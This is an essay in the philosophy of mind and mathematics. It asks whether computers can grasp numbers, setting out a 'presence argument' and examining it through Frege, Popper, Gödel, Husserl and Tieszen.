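# Can a machine grasp mathematical objects? Intentionality, consciousness and computational accounts of understanding

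## The question and the ideas behind it

Whether a computer can understand mathematics, rather than just produce correct mathematics, is a question in the philosophy of mind, and the answer depends partly on what mathematics is about. Suppose a pupil is learning why there is no largest prime number. She multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so any prime that does divide it must be missing from the list. She tries this with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, gets 30,031, finds that it equals 59 times 509, and sees that the proof never needed 30,031 to be prime. A program whose only instruction is to print the text of that proof would produce the same words she wrote in her exercise book.

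Almost everyone agrees that the pupil understands the proof and the program does not. People disagree about why, and about whether a better program would understand it. One traditional explanation is that the pupil is thinking about numbers, while the program is only manipulating symbols. Some philosophers have used this explanation to argue that no computer, however capable, understands mathematics.

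### Numbers, and thoughts about them

Numbers are the usual example of *abstract objects*, which have no location in space or time and exert no physical force. It makes no sense, for example, to ask where the cosine function was last Tuesday (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abstract Objects*, 2001). Chess is harder to classify because it is not a physical thing, yet people seem to have invented it at a particular time and carried it from India to Persia. Such problems rarely arise in pure mathematics.

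*Platonism* is the view that mathematical objects exist independently of anyone's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* splits it into three theses: mathematical objects exist, they are abstract, and they are independent. For instance, there is a smallest prime with more than 10<sup>100</sup> digits. No one will ever write it out, but a platonist holds that it exists and that it existed before people did. Nominalists hold that there are no abstract objects.

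To *grasp* a number, or a truth about numbers, is to have it in mind rather than just handle a sign for it. Someone who recites the prime-number proof in a language she does not speak is only handling signs. The logician Gottlob Frege liked the metaphor because a hand closes on something that already exists. He wrote in 1897 that what we grasp is "already there and all we do is take possession of it" (*Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*). Frege was talking about grasping thoughts, by which he meant the senses of whole sentences. The thought that 2 is prime has a part corresponding to the numeral "2", but on this view the number is not that part, any more than Mont Blanc, with its snow and ice, is part of a thought about its height. Frege held that thoughts are also non-spatial and more or less timeless, so they count as abstract too, and "grasp" is now used for both thoughts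 and numbers.

Thoughts are about things, a property philosophers call *intentionality*. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, observe that someone's idea may be about 7, but the number itself is not about anything. The thing a thought is about need not exist. For example, the school version of the proof that there are infinitely many primes begins by supposing that there is a largest prime, and a pupil can reason about that number for several lines before finding that it does not exist. So the fact that people can think about numbers does not by itself show that numbers exist.

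The numeral 7 on a page is also about 7, but only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If its owners move it unaltered to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight and size, the same internal state now registers quarter-balboas because the owners' purposes have changed. *Original* intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right. Searle and Fodor, among others, believe that human thoughts have it, while Dennett thinks the distinction between original and derived intentionality is an illusion.

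Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, defines original intentionality as aboutness that cannot be explained by the aboutness of something else. This definition leaves open whether it has a physical explanation in terms of things that are not about anything, such as causal connections or biological functions. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano is reputed to have thought it does not, while most recent philosophers think it does. Jerry Fodor, for example, believed in original intentionality but also held that if aboutness is real, it "must really be something else". The claim that minds have original intentionality therefore does not by itself imply that machines lack it.

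*Consciousness* here means experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses the familiar formula that there is something it is like to be a conscious system, and gives the taste of chocolate as an example. Mathematical examples are less vivid, but when the pupil sees why the remainder has to be one, something changes for her that does not change when she takes a teacher's word for it. *Mathematical intuition* is this experience of seeming to see that a claim is true, or what a concept involves, without deriving it by rule. An object is *present to consciousness* when a conscious experience is an experience of that object. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Elijah Chudnoff's example is the intuition that two circles can share at most two points, in which a person also seems to be aware of circularity,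 the thing that makes the claim true.

### Symbols and machines

*Syntax* is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. A rule of logic permits one to write "B" given "A" and "if A then B", and anybody can follow it without knowing what A or B means. Ellerman (1995), in *The Semantics Differentiation of Minds and Machines*, uses this distinction to separate minds from machines, arguing that a computer handles symbols by their form alone, whatever people intend them to mean.

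The standard mathematical model of such a device is the *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A scanner moves along an endless tape, one cell at a time, reading, writing and erasing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Suppose the number three is written as three strokes, the scanner starts on the leftmost, and the machine has two rules: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. The machine halts with four strokes on the tape. The same rules add one to any number written this way, although neither rule refers to numbers. Turing argued that machines of this kind can carry out any symbolic procedure a person could follow by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that nearly everyone since has agreed.

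A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough that a Turing machine could list every theorem. The usual axioms of arithmetic (zero follows no number, every number has a successor, and so on) form one such system, and one of its theorems is that there is no largest prime. Such a system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction.

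*Functionalism* is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states. Believing that 97 is prime would be whatever state results from a failed search for divisors (or from trusting a teacher), makes a person who wants to factorise 97 give up, and produces a "yes" when someone asks whether it is prime. Neurons can play that role, and perhaps silicon can too. Nothing in the one-line printing program plays it, so functionalists can easily deny that the program understands anything.

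The *computational theory of mind* holds that thinking is computation over internal representations. It is often held together with functionalism, but it is a theory of what mental processes are, while functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. Hilary Putnam held both views in the 1960s, and identified mental states with the states of a machine much like Turing's. Ned Block and Fodor objected that such a machine has only finitely many states, while there is no limit to the thoughts a person could have. For example, a person can wonder of any number whether it is prime. To solve this problem, Fodor proposed an inner language with a finite vocabulary, whose words can be combined into an unlimited number of sentences, just as ten digits are enough to write every numeral.

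Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, also describes a connectionist version of the theory, which does without sentence-like symbols. On this version, the mind resembles a network of simple units whose connections change with learning. The logician's notion of syntax fits such a network loosely, but a digital computer running one still follows rules for handling numerals, and would follow them the same way whatever the numerals stood for.

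### The presence argument

With those terms to hand, the argument takes five steps. Call it the presence argument.

1. Abstract objects exert no physical force.
2. An abstract object can therefore make a difference to a subject's thought only if the subject grasps it.
3. To grasp an abstract object is to have it present to consciousness.
4. The physical and formal features of its symbols fix what a computer does, and these features do not amount to consciousness.
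5. So no computer grasps mathematical objects.

Most platonists accept step 1, many as a matter of definition. Nominalists such as Hartry Field deny that there are any such objects, and David Lewis identified events like the fall of Rome with set-theoretic constructions, which would make some sets causes. It is hard to say exactly what the step rules out. Suppose John's thinking about Pythagoras' theorem leads him to mention it. The theorem has some part in the event that moved his lips, as a rock has some part in the event that broke a window. Yet we say that the rock caused something and the theorem did not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey finds no settled account of the difference.

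Step 2 comes from Frege and, later, Karl Popper, who both held that abstract objects act only through a mind. Frege wrote that thoughts act "by being grasped and taken to be true", in an essay that *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (Rousse, 2015) examines. A nominalist rejects this step and has to attribute to words, diagrams and brains all the influence that Frege attributed to thoughts.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which draws on Kurt Gödel and Edmund Husserl, who compared knowledge of mathematical objects to perception. Functionalists deny this step. So do Bernard Linsky and Edward Zalta, who are platonists but hold that a description that singles out one abstract object is enough for acquaintance with it.

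Step 3 has to cover every case of grasping, and the best-developed recent defence of awareness of abstract objects establishes less than that. In *Awareness of Abstract Objects*, Chudnoff (2012) argues that *some* mathematical intuitions make people aware of abstract objects, and adopts Husserl's distinction between beholding such an object and merely thinking of it. But if a person can merely think of a set, she can have it in mind without the sort of presence that Chudnoff defends. Frege's text does not give step 3 much support either. Frege did say that something in the thinker's consciousness must be aimed at the thought, but Rousse argues that, on Frege's view, our capacity to use and understand language enables us to grasp thoughts, and a capacity is not obviously an experience.

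Step 1 also makes step 3 harder to defend. If numbers cause nothing, they cause no experiences, and it becomes unclear what could make an experience an experience *of* numbers. Chudnoff replies that an object may partly constitute an experience without causing it. The philosopher Witmer admires much of Chudnoff's later book on intuition but finds its account of our awareness of abstract objects hard to believe.

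Step 4 contains a claim that both sides accept. An archived edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes an account on which human reasoning too responds only to the syntax of inner symbols, though the symbols also have meanings. The two sides disagree about whether such processes could amount to consciousness. Computational functionalists think they could, because they hold that computational organisation settles whether a system is conscious. John Searle is the best-known opponent, although the claim he defended was slightly different. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he held that running a program is never enough by itself for *intentionality*, and he later called it a simple logical truth that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Against this, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* cites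 Haugeland's formula that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself, and Dennett's more modest view that a machine driven by syntax can approximate one driven by meaning well enough.

Step 4 as worded has two problems. First, it applies to brains as well as computers. If no physical features could amount to consciousness, a pupil whose mind depended on her brain alone would be in the same position as the program. Searle thinks that physical processes in the brain do suffice for intentionality, so a defender who agrees with him must limit the step to the physical features that computers have. Second, "amount to" is too weak to support the conclusion. Campero and colleagues point out that, as David Chalmers has argued, the right computation might produce consciousness by a law of nature even if consciousness is something more than computation. A computer could then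 have numbers present to its consciousness even though its symbol-handling was not itself the consciousness. To reach step 5, the defender has to say that a computer's features neither are consciousness nor produce it.

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) defends the claim in its title without qualification, and functionalists reject that claim. Landgrebe and Smith reason that a machine can emulate only what mathematics can model, and that mathematics cannot model will or consciousness. A machine's version of the mind will therefore be partial at best, as a forecast is a partial emulation of the weather. This comparison counts less against machines in mathematics than elsewhere, because a simulated calculation gives the actual sum, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain. Searle's conclusion was narrower than theirs. In the abstract of *Minds Brains and Programs*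 (1980), he wrote that "only a machine could think", meaning a brain or something with a brain's causal powers, so an artefact might understand arithmetic if it did so by more than running a program.

### Three claims about machines

People who argue about machines and mathematics often have one of these claims in view while defending another:

- Machines cannot match human mathematical results.
- Machines can match human results without understanding.
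- Machines that match human results thereby understand.

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that machines cannot match us, based on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They reject *mechanism*, the thesis that the human mind, at least in mathematics, is equivalent to some Turing machine. *Kurt Gödel and the Logic of Concepts (2024)* links the methods by which mathematicians deepen their understanding, which no machine can imitate, with what Gödel called mathematical intuition. Gödel himself was more guarded than Lucas and Penrose, and conceded that nobody yet understood the process well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure. The performance of machines in mathematics bears directly on the claim that they cannot match us. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of the first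 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was simpler than the original.

The presence argument does not support Lucas and Penrose. It concerns what a computer grasps, and a defender can accept that a computer might print every theorem humans will ever prove and grasp none of them. The claim that machines can match us without understanding has the advantage that no list of theorems could refute it. Critics will see this as a weakness, because they will wonder what would count as evidence for or against it.

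The claim that matching results is enough comes most directly from Turing's 1950 proposal to ask whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation instead of whether it could think. Block answered that a machine could pass such a test without anything close to thought. Functionalists can agree with Block, because their view concerns how a system is organised to produce an answer as well as the answer itself. For example, two programs may put the same list in the same order, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by merging shorter sorted lists. If understanding depends on method, two machines could prove the same theorems and only one of them understand what it had proved, and a functionalist would need to examine how both work to find out which.

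## Frege and Popper: abstract objects act only through a mind

Step 2 of the presence argument, that an abstract object can affect a subject's thought only if the subject grasps it, goes back to *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918), in which Frege tried to show that thoughts are not private. He asked whether Pythagoras' theorem could be an idea in somebody's mind, like a mood or an impression of green. If it were, each person would have their own theorem, and no two people could contradict each other about it. They would be like people arguing about whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. But nobody can see or touch the theorem, so it is not a physical thing either. Frege concluded that thoughts belong to a "third realm". They resemble physical things in needing no owner, and ideas in being out of reach of the senses.

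This left Frege with a difficulty, because a timeless thing that never did anything would be nothing to us, and we would have no reason to call it real. He answered with the remark behind step 2, that thoughts act through the people who grasp and accept them. Suppose a carpenter who accepts Pythagoras' theorem works out that a frame three metres by four needs a diagonal brace of five metres, and cuts one. The theorem influenced where the saw cut, but only through events in the carpenter's mind.

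Frege contrasted communicating a thought with handing over a hammer. The hammer passes from one person's control to another's, and the new owner's grip presses on it and slightly shifts its parts. A speaker who communicates a thought keeps it, and the hearer who grasps it leaves it essentially unchanged. Frege concluded that thoughts have a reality quite unlike that of things. He added that they would have no effects without the activity of thinkers, "at least so far as we can see", a qualification that step 2 omits.

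Frege never explained how grasping works. In his unpublished "Logic" of 1897, which Rousse quotes, he called the process "perhaps the most mysterious of all", because it happens in a mind yet reaches something that is not mental. He thought logic did not need an answer. Rousse sides with scholars who doubt that Frege was describing a realm. They think he was redescribing the difference between asserting something and expressing a feeling. If so, we can infer little from his remarks about what can affect what. Burge (1992), in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, defends the older, platonist reading. He points out that Frege called thoughts "absolutely independent of our thinking" and never qualified the claim in decades of writing. Burge's reading seems more likely, because someone who believed that thoughts rest on human practices would probably have said so.

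### Popper's three worlds

Karl Popper built a larger theory on the same idea. *Three Worlds* (Popper, 1978) divides what exists into physical things (world 1), mental states and processes (world 2), and the products of the human mind, such as theories, symphonies and numbers (world 3). A printed copy of *Hamlet* belongs to world 1, while the play that all copies share belongs to world 3.

In his earlier lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper says that this third world most closely resembles Frege's contents of thought. But unlike Frege, he thinks numbers are a human product, which began when people invented counting, so he is not a platonist in the strict sense. He still thinks this product has properties nobody put there. For example, people invented the number sequence and then discovered that the primes in it never run out.

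Popper bases his argument that such things are real on a test of reality. We are surest of the reality of things we can handle and drop, and we call magnetic fields and X-rays real because they affect things of that kind. So whatever can affect physical things, directly or indirectly, is real. Theories pass this test, as when Einstein derived E = mc² from special relativity and atom bombs were built some decades later.

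Popper expects a dualist, who believes only in physical things and minds, to give the credit to Einstein's thinking rather than to the theory, and a materialist to give it to Einstein's brain and the printed papers. To answer them, he has to show that a theory is more than anybody's thinking of it or any copy of it. He points out that special relativity had consequences Einstein did not think of in 1905, and may have others that nobody will ever think of. Theories can also contradict each other, which is a relation between their contents, not between episodes of thinking. His mathematical example is the sequence of natural numbers. It is infinite, so nothing physical could embody it, yet people investigate it and what they find surprises them.

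In *The Self and its Brain* (1977), Popper and Eccles say they cannot solve the mind-body problem, but Popper argues in his half of the book that world 3 changes the physical world. His best case comes from the history of logic. Frege had finished his major work on the foundations of arithmetic, and part of it was already in print, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Russell showed that Frege's system was inconsistent because it allowed a class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. The inconsistency had existed for years before anyone knew of it, and during that time no one's brain was in a state that would have made them say the manuscript contained it. When Frege read the letter, he saw the problem, was badly shaken, and wrote that arithmetic was tottering. If the system had been consistent, Russell's proof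 would not have applied to it and Frege would not have written those words.

The inconsistency had no effect on Frege until someone noticed it. Popper generalises from cases like this and says that, as far as he knows, a theory always affects the physical world indirectly, through a mind that has grasped it. Before relativity could lead to the bomb, physicists had to take an interest in the theory, work out what followed and understand it. So Popper accepts step 1 only in the sense that abstract objects never act directly on physical things. Frege had denied that thoughts interact with anything, but Popper says there is "genuine causal interaction" between the number sequence and the person studying it. He compares the sequence to a man sitting for his portrait, who affects the painter while doing very little.

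### Whether the copies do all the work

A materialist can accept every event in the story of Russell's letter and still deny that an abstract inconsistency helped cause any of them. Frege's axioms and rules fit on a few sheets of paper. Ink, eyes and two trained brains are enough to produce a contradiction from those sheets, and then a distressed sentence in Frege's handwriting. The infinity of the numbers does not change this, since the pupil who proved that there is no largest prime needed only a few lines in an exercise book.

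Popper would reply that we cannot say what the sheets have in common with a German edition, an English translation and a memory of either without mentioning their content, which a translator tries to preserve. This is a good reason to mention contents when explaining what people do, but it is less clear that it shows contents to be causes.

Suppose a small child who cannot count tries to arrange thirteen square tiles into a solid rectangle more than one tile wide. Every attempt fails because thirteen is prime, and the child decides that it can't be done. The number exerted no force on the tiles, and nobody had to grasp that it is prime. If explaining the failure counts as making a difference, then an abstract fact has changed what the child thinks without anyone grasping it, and step 2 is false. If it does not count, a defender of Popper has to say why the inconsistency in Frege's system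 did more than explain what happened. The defender could answer that Frege responded to the inconsistency *as* an inconsistency, whereas the child was unaware that thirteen is prime. That seems right, but it turns step 2 into a narrower claim about responding to reasons.

### Computers, and how much mind Popper requires

Popper says in *Three Worlds* that computers can work out the logical consequences of a theory if we have built them and thought out their programs. He answered "an emphatic 'No'" to the question of whether computers think, but was more hesitant about future machines. He reasoned that consciousness has a biological function and that a machine is unlikely to be conscious unless it needs to be, so we would probably have to create artificial life first. This guess about how consciousness arises would not rule out a conscious machine that understood arithmetic.

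Popper also accepted that computers can produce world 3 objects. In the earlier lecture he imagines a computer that prints tables of logarithms to fifty decimal places. Libraries shelve the tables and no one ever looks at many of the figures, but each figure still contains objective knowledge. If an engineer connected such a computer to a lathe, a result that nobody had ever grasped would help determine the shape of a piece of metal. Popper could rightly say that the programmer's mind had intervened, but the programmer grasped the method, not the result.

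Popper (1953) argues in *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* that a machine would not describe or argue even if it met any behavioural specification his opponents chose. A wall thermometer registers the temperature, but we hold its maker responsible for the description, and Popper thinks the same would be true of a more complex machine. He rejects the objection that two things with no observable difference do not differ, because a perfectly forged pound note is still not genuine. But a pound note is genuine because of where it came from, so the comparison assumes that understanding also depends on its origin, which is the question at issue.

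Popper's thesis requires a mind, but not necessarily consciousness. World 2 includes dreams and subconscious experiences, and in the lecture on knowledge he also includes "perhaps" dispositions to behave in certain ways. Summing up the case of Russell's letter, he calls the events linking world 3 to world 1 "mental, and partly even conscious". None of this supports step 3, which requires the object to be present to consciousness. If a disposition to behave can belong to world 2, even a functionalist might be able to accept the thesis.

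Frege held that something in the thinker's consciousness must aim at the thought. This makes consciousness necessary for grasping a thought, but it does not imply that we experience the thought itself. In *Der Gedanke*, Frege also said that we do not see a thought as we see a star. Gödel and Husserl, by contrast, compared grasping with perception.

### What a faulty computer falls short of

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1932 that if his opinions resulted from chemical processes in his brain, they were determined by the laws of chemistry, not those of logic. He withdrew the argument in 1954. Popper thought it failed as it stood but was worth repairing, and he revised it in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, a section of his half of *The Self and its Brain*. He first concedes that a computer can work in full accordance with the laws of logic even if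 the laws of physics determine everything it does. So an opponent of machine understanding cannot argue that a process is unable to follow logic just because it is physically determined.

The rest is mostly a dialogue between an "interactionist", who speaks for Popper, and a "physicalist". The interactionist says that computers obey logic because people used a great deal of logic to design them. The physicalist replies that natural selection and schooling have done for brains roughly what designers do for computers. Both agree that computers and brains make mistakes, and the interactionist asks what they fall short of when they do.

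The physicalist suggests other computers, other brains, or logic textbooks. But textbooks also contain mistakes, and recognising one requires a standard. The physicalist then says the standard is whatever principles nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept the principles because they are valid, or whether the principles are valid because logicians accept them. The natural answer is the first, which seems to admit that validity exists apart from anyone's dispositions. So the physicalist proposes instead that the standards are habits of inference that have helped people to survive. The interactionist replies that a disposition must be a disposition to do something, and that specifying it requires describing the routine, which reintroduces the abstract standard.

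The physicalist proposes to build a logical computer and define the standards of logic as the relations between its inputs and its outputs. The interactionist answers that the computer may break down. Suppose it also sets the standard for arithmetic, and a fault makes it print 30,013 as the product of 59 and 509. By the definition, 30,013 would then be the right answer. Popper adds that two computers can be physically very different and obey the same logic, while a tiny physical difference can make one of two near-identical machines go wrong. Defining a valid inference as a useful one also fails, because valid inference preserves truth but not usefulness. For example, one can validly infer from any useful theory that 1 = 1.

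Popper concluded that materialism may still be true, but that a materialist is not entitled to claim the support of rational argument, because materialism leaves out the standards of rational argument. This would not trouble a materialist who is also a platonist about logic, since such a person believes that minds are physical and validity is abstract.

The dialogue helps less with the question about machines than it seems to, because in it computers and brains alike can meet the standard or fall short of it. Popper does not show that people respond to validity in a way that computers cannot. Whether anything physical could settle which standard a particular machine ought to meet is a further question. Popper's account of how we came by logic is also hard to reconcile with the thesis that an abstract thing has effects only once a mind has grasped it. He allows that valid inference spread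 partly because it was useful for survival. If so, validity already had effects among creatures that had not grasped it.

### Whether the argument rules out brains

The objection that step 4 counts against brains as well as computers would not have surprised Frege. In his 1897 notes, he remarked that it would be as absurd to call the dance of atoms in his own brain true as to call an eddy in a river true.

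Popper accepted the consequence openly. In the 1953 paper he describes a machine that says "Mike" whenever a certain ginger cat comes into view. The machine seems to be a physical model of naming only because we already understand what a name is, and so pick out the cat and the word as the two ends of a causal chain. The chain itself starts earlier, since the machine had to be ready to respond before the cat appeared, and it continues afterwards as the machine goes on to some further state. Popper notes that the same is true of a human being who says "Mike", if one considers only the causes. In December 1952, after the economist Friedrich Hayek sent him a book on the mind, he had written to Hayek that he could show that "a causal theory of the mind cannot be true". *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2013) reproduces the letter. Feser, who defends the argument in *Some brief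 arguments for dualism, Part V* (2008), also takes it to count against every causal theory of the mind, including theories that have nothing to do with computers.

Popper therefore needed something that people have and machines lack, and he proposed a mind that is not wholly physical. He wrote that when someone sees that a theory is contradictory and says so, they start a chain of physical events that has no sufficient physical cause. On this view, the physical world is open to influence from outside. Eccles, a neurophysiologist, thought that the brain detects and amplifies this influence. He later suggested that the influence acts on the release of neurotransmitter at nerve endings, which is partly random.

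Popper's evidence for this bold claim about brains in *Three Worlds* is thin. He argues that human brains have probably changed very little in a hundred years while our surroundings have changed beyond recognition, so the change must have begun in our theories. But brains with the same anatomy can store different things, and each generation inherits more written knowledge than the last. A materialist can therefore explain new surroundings, such as airports, without assuming a gap in physics.

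Even if Popper were right, machines would not obviously be excluded. If a non-physical mind can influence chance events in a nerve ending, he gives no reason why it could not do so in some other device that depends on chance events. He does say that once we completely understand how a machine works and who designed it, we will see that it differs from a thermometer only in complexity. But on a physical view of the brain, completely understanding the brain would show the same thing about it. Popper denies that physical causes are sufficient for what brains do. A defender of the presence argument who does not accept that denial is left with Searle's answer.

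### How anyone could know about numbers

Frege and Popper also have to explain how people can have correct beliefs about numbers. Paul Benacerraf presented this problem as a dilemma in 1973. "There is a prime between 90 and 100" looks like the same kind of sentence as "There is a pub between the church and the station". If it is, it is true because an object, the number 97, exists and has the right properties. But people know about the pub through a causal connection, such as having walked past it, and 97 does not cause anything, so they cannot know about it in the same way. The alternative is to say that a true mathematical claim is just one that people can prove from their axioms. This makes mathematical knowledge easy to explain, but leaves it unclear why being provable should make a claim true in the same sense as the claim about the pub.

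Benacerraf relied on a causal theory of knowledge that many philosophers have since given up. Burge reports that Frege's attitude to numbers having no effects seems to have been "so what?". In the 1980s Hartry Field restated the challenge without the causal theory. If platonists are right, the claims mathematicians accept are nearly always true, and Field asked for an explanation. Proof explains much of this, because valid steps lead from true axioms to true theorems, but it does not explain why mathematicians settled on true axioms. Numbers and mathematicians do not influence each other, and nothing seems to influence both.

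Saying that mathematicians grasp the numbers does not help, because grasping is what needs explaining. Field's question is about the axioms people accept, and people could have accepted different ones, so the question still needs an answer even if, as a platonist might reply, the truths of arithmetic could not have been otherwise. Popper is slightly better placed because he thinks we made the number sequence, and it is no surprise that we know about something we made. But he also says that the sequence has properties we did not give it, and he does not explain how a mind detects them.

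Richard Tieszen looks for the missing explanation in Husserl's account of intuition. Burge finds two replies in Frege. One is that perception is not purely causal either. Seeing that there is a tree requires grasping a thought as well as having visual impressions, and grasping a thought is not a causal relation. So nobody can use perception as the model of knowledge and then object to grasping because it is non-causal. This is a fair point against Benacerraf, but Field can answer that perception has a causal part, which arithmetic lacks, and that this part explains why people usually see trees where there are trees.

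Burge puts more weight on the other reply, that talk of "access" to a third realm is a mistake. To judge is to aim at truth, so anyone who judges is subject to the laws of logic. Someone who rejected the most basic of these laws, such as the law that everything is identical with itself, would be unable to think. On this view there is no gap between thinkers and basic logical truths, because accepting those truths is part of being a thinker.

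This may explain our reliability about very simple logic, but it is harder to extend to the axioms of a whole theory. Frege believed that arithmetic followed from logic, and he had accepted as a logical law, with some misgivings, the axiom that led to Russell's contradiction. He could still think perfectly well while accepting it. The reply also does little to support step 3, because according to Burge, Frege required a thinker to acknowledge the basic laws "at least implicitly", and people can reason in accordance with a law all their lives without ever being conscious of it.

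## Gödel, Husserl and Tieszen on consciousness of mathematical objects

Frege called grasping mysterious and took the matter no further, but his contemporary Edmund Husserl tried to describe it. Husserl founded *phenomenology*, the study of conscious experience from the point of view of the person having it. He thought careful description would show how people can be conscious of numbers and sets as well as of trees and cups. Kurt Gödel began studying Husserl's work in 1959, and the American philosopher Richard Tieszen later tried to build a theory of mathematical knowledge from Husserl's and Gödel's ideas. Step 3 of the presence argument, that grasping an abstract object means having it present to consciousness, needs an account of this kind because without one "present" is just a visual metaphor.

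### Empty and fulfilled aims

On Husserl's account, a conscious act such as perceiving, remembering or judging is directed at an object through a meaning. A person can think of the same object through different meanings. For example, a pupil can think of 97 as the 25th prime without realising that it is also the largest prime below 100.

A thought can be about an object that doesn't exist, such as the largest prime. In "Consciousness of Abstract Objects", a chapter of Smith and Thomasson's *Phenomenology and Philosophy of Mind* (2005), Tieszen recalls seeing a house in the Hollywood hills that turned out to be two walls on a film set. His belief was about a house although there was no house, so the belief's meaning must have directed it. This helps explain how we can think about numbers, which cannot causally affect our minds.

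An aim is *empty* when someone understands what they are thinking of but does not yet have evidence that things are that way. It is *fulfilled* when the thing turns up as the meaning led them to expect, and *frustrated* when it does not, as with the house. Tieszen (2015), in *Eidetic results in transcendental phenomenology*, gives the mathematical example of asking whether at least two of any three zebras are the same sex. One could inspect zebras in threes, which Tieszen calls "rather dim-witted". Anybody who understands the question has an empty aim, and to fulfil it they only need to list the possible combinations (three females, two females and a male, one female and two males, three males) and see that each includes two of the same sex.

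### Seeing a theorem in a pattern of dots

Husserl held that consciousness of abstract objects builds on simpler acts, starting with ordinary perception. Suppose a pupil puts down one dot, adds three more around it in an L shape to make a square, then five more to make a larger square, then seven. Here is the result, with each dot replaced by the number of the L it belongs to:

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
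2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

At first she sees only dots. Then she picks out the Ls and relates them to one another and to the whole square. Husserl regarded this as a new kind of act, because a relation isn't visible the way a dot is. He called awareness of relations, collections and numbers *categorial intuition*. She also ignores the colour and spacing of the dots and attends only to how many there are. Tieszen calls this abstraction. In the same way, we can ignore the differences between a pen, a pencil and an eraser and count three things, as we can with a cup, a cigarette and a match.

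She now guesses that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². She takes this claim to cover every *n*, including squares too big to draw, but so far her aim is mostly empty. The cases she has drawn do not prove it. If she put points on a circle and joined every pair with a straight line, one to five points would divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. She might expect 32 from six points, but the most she can get is 31.

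*Variation* helps with the dots. She imagines squares of different sizes and looks for what stays the same. To enlarge a square of side *n*, she needs *n* dots along the top, *n* down the side and one for the corner, which makes 2*n* + 1. The previous L took 2*n* − 1, so this is always the next odd number, and the reasoning does not depend on *n* being 4. She has also idealised, since she is now thinking about perfectly even rows and squares that nobody could take in at a glance. Finally, she can write (*n* + 1)² = *n*² + (2*n* + 1), which does not refer to dots.

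This seems a good description of a familiar experience, and it gives "present to consciousness" some content. But the phrase could mean two things. If an object is present only when the aim is fulfilled, step 3 is false, because mathematicians understood Fermat's last theorem for more than three centuries before anyone proved it. If a conscious aim is enough, step 3 is more plausible, but then the largest prime can be present to someone even though it does not exist. A defender of the presence argument should choose the second, weaker meaning. The question is then whether a machine can consciously aim at something under a meaning.

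### Gödel on perceiving concepts

Gödel compared mathematical knowledge with perception before he had read much Husserl. *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition* (Beccuti, 2024) describes Gödel's unpublished paper of the 1950s against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that mathematics follows from conventions about symbols and has no content of its own. Gödel replied that the conventions must be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction, including false predictions about the weather. But by his own second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Proving it requires abstract concepts, which the conventions were supposed to make unnecessary. He concluded that we must either accept axioms because they work, as in physics, or find that they can be "directly perceived to be true".

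In a 1954 letter, which Tieszen (2008) quotes in *Elements of Gödel's Turn to Transcendental Phenomenology*, Gödel described abstract entities as "a second plane of reality", as independent of our thinking as nature is. He thought we perceive concepts, such as the concept of a set, and can learn to perceive them better. One of his examples was Turing's work on mechanical procedures. People had followed such procedures for centuries without being able to define them, and Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that Turing had brought people to "the right perspective" to see the concept sharply.

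One could also say that Turing replaced a vague concept with a precise one of his own. Gödel's description has some support, because other logicians in the 1930s arrived at quite different definitions that turned out to be equivalent. This suggests that they were not free to define the concept however they liked, but it does not show that they perceived anything, since they were all trying to capture the same human practice of calculating by rule.

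Tieszen (2002), in *Gödel and the intuition of concepts*, uses Husserl to explain what this perception might be. Even ordinary perception goes beyond sensation. A viewer can see the duck-rabbit drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit although its lines stay the same, and a cup looks like one object although its appearance changes as one walks around it. Gödel made a similar point about forming the idea of one object out of its many aspects. If perceiving a cup involves finding something constant in what varies, the pupil who finds what is constant in squares of every size is doing something similar. The comparison is weakest where Benacerraf's problem arises because, unlike a cup, a number does not help to cause its appearances.

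How far Gödel followed Husserl is uncertain. Kennedy (2013), reviewing Tieszen's book *After Gödel*, notes that Gödel never delivered his 1961 lecture endorsing phenomenology and left it off both of his lists of what he could publish.

### The charge against Turing

In a 1972 note, Gödel accused Turing of a philosophical error. Turing had argued in 1936 that a person doing a calculation needs only finitely many states of mind. Gödel took this as an attempt to show that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". Gödel argued that we understand abstract terms more precisely as we use them, and acquire new ones, so the number of the mind's states may grow without limit even if it is finite at any one time.

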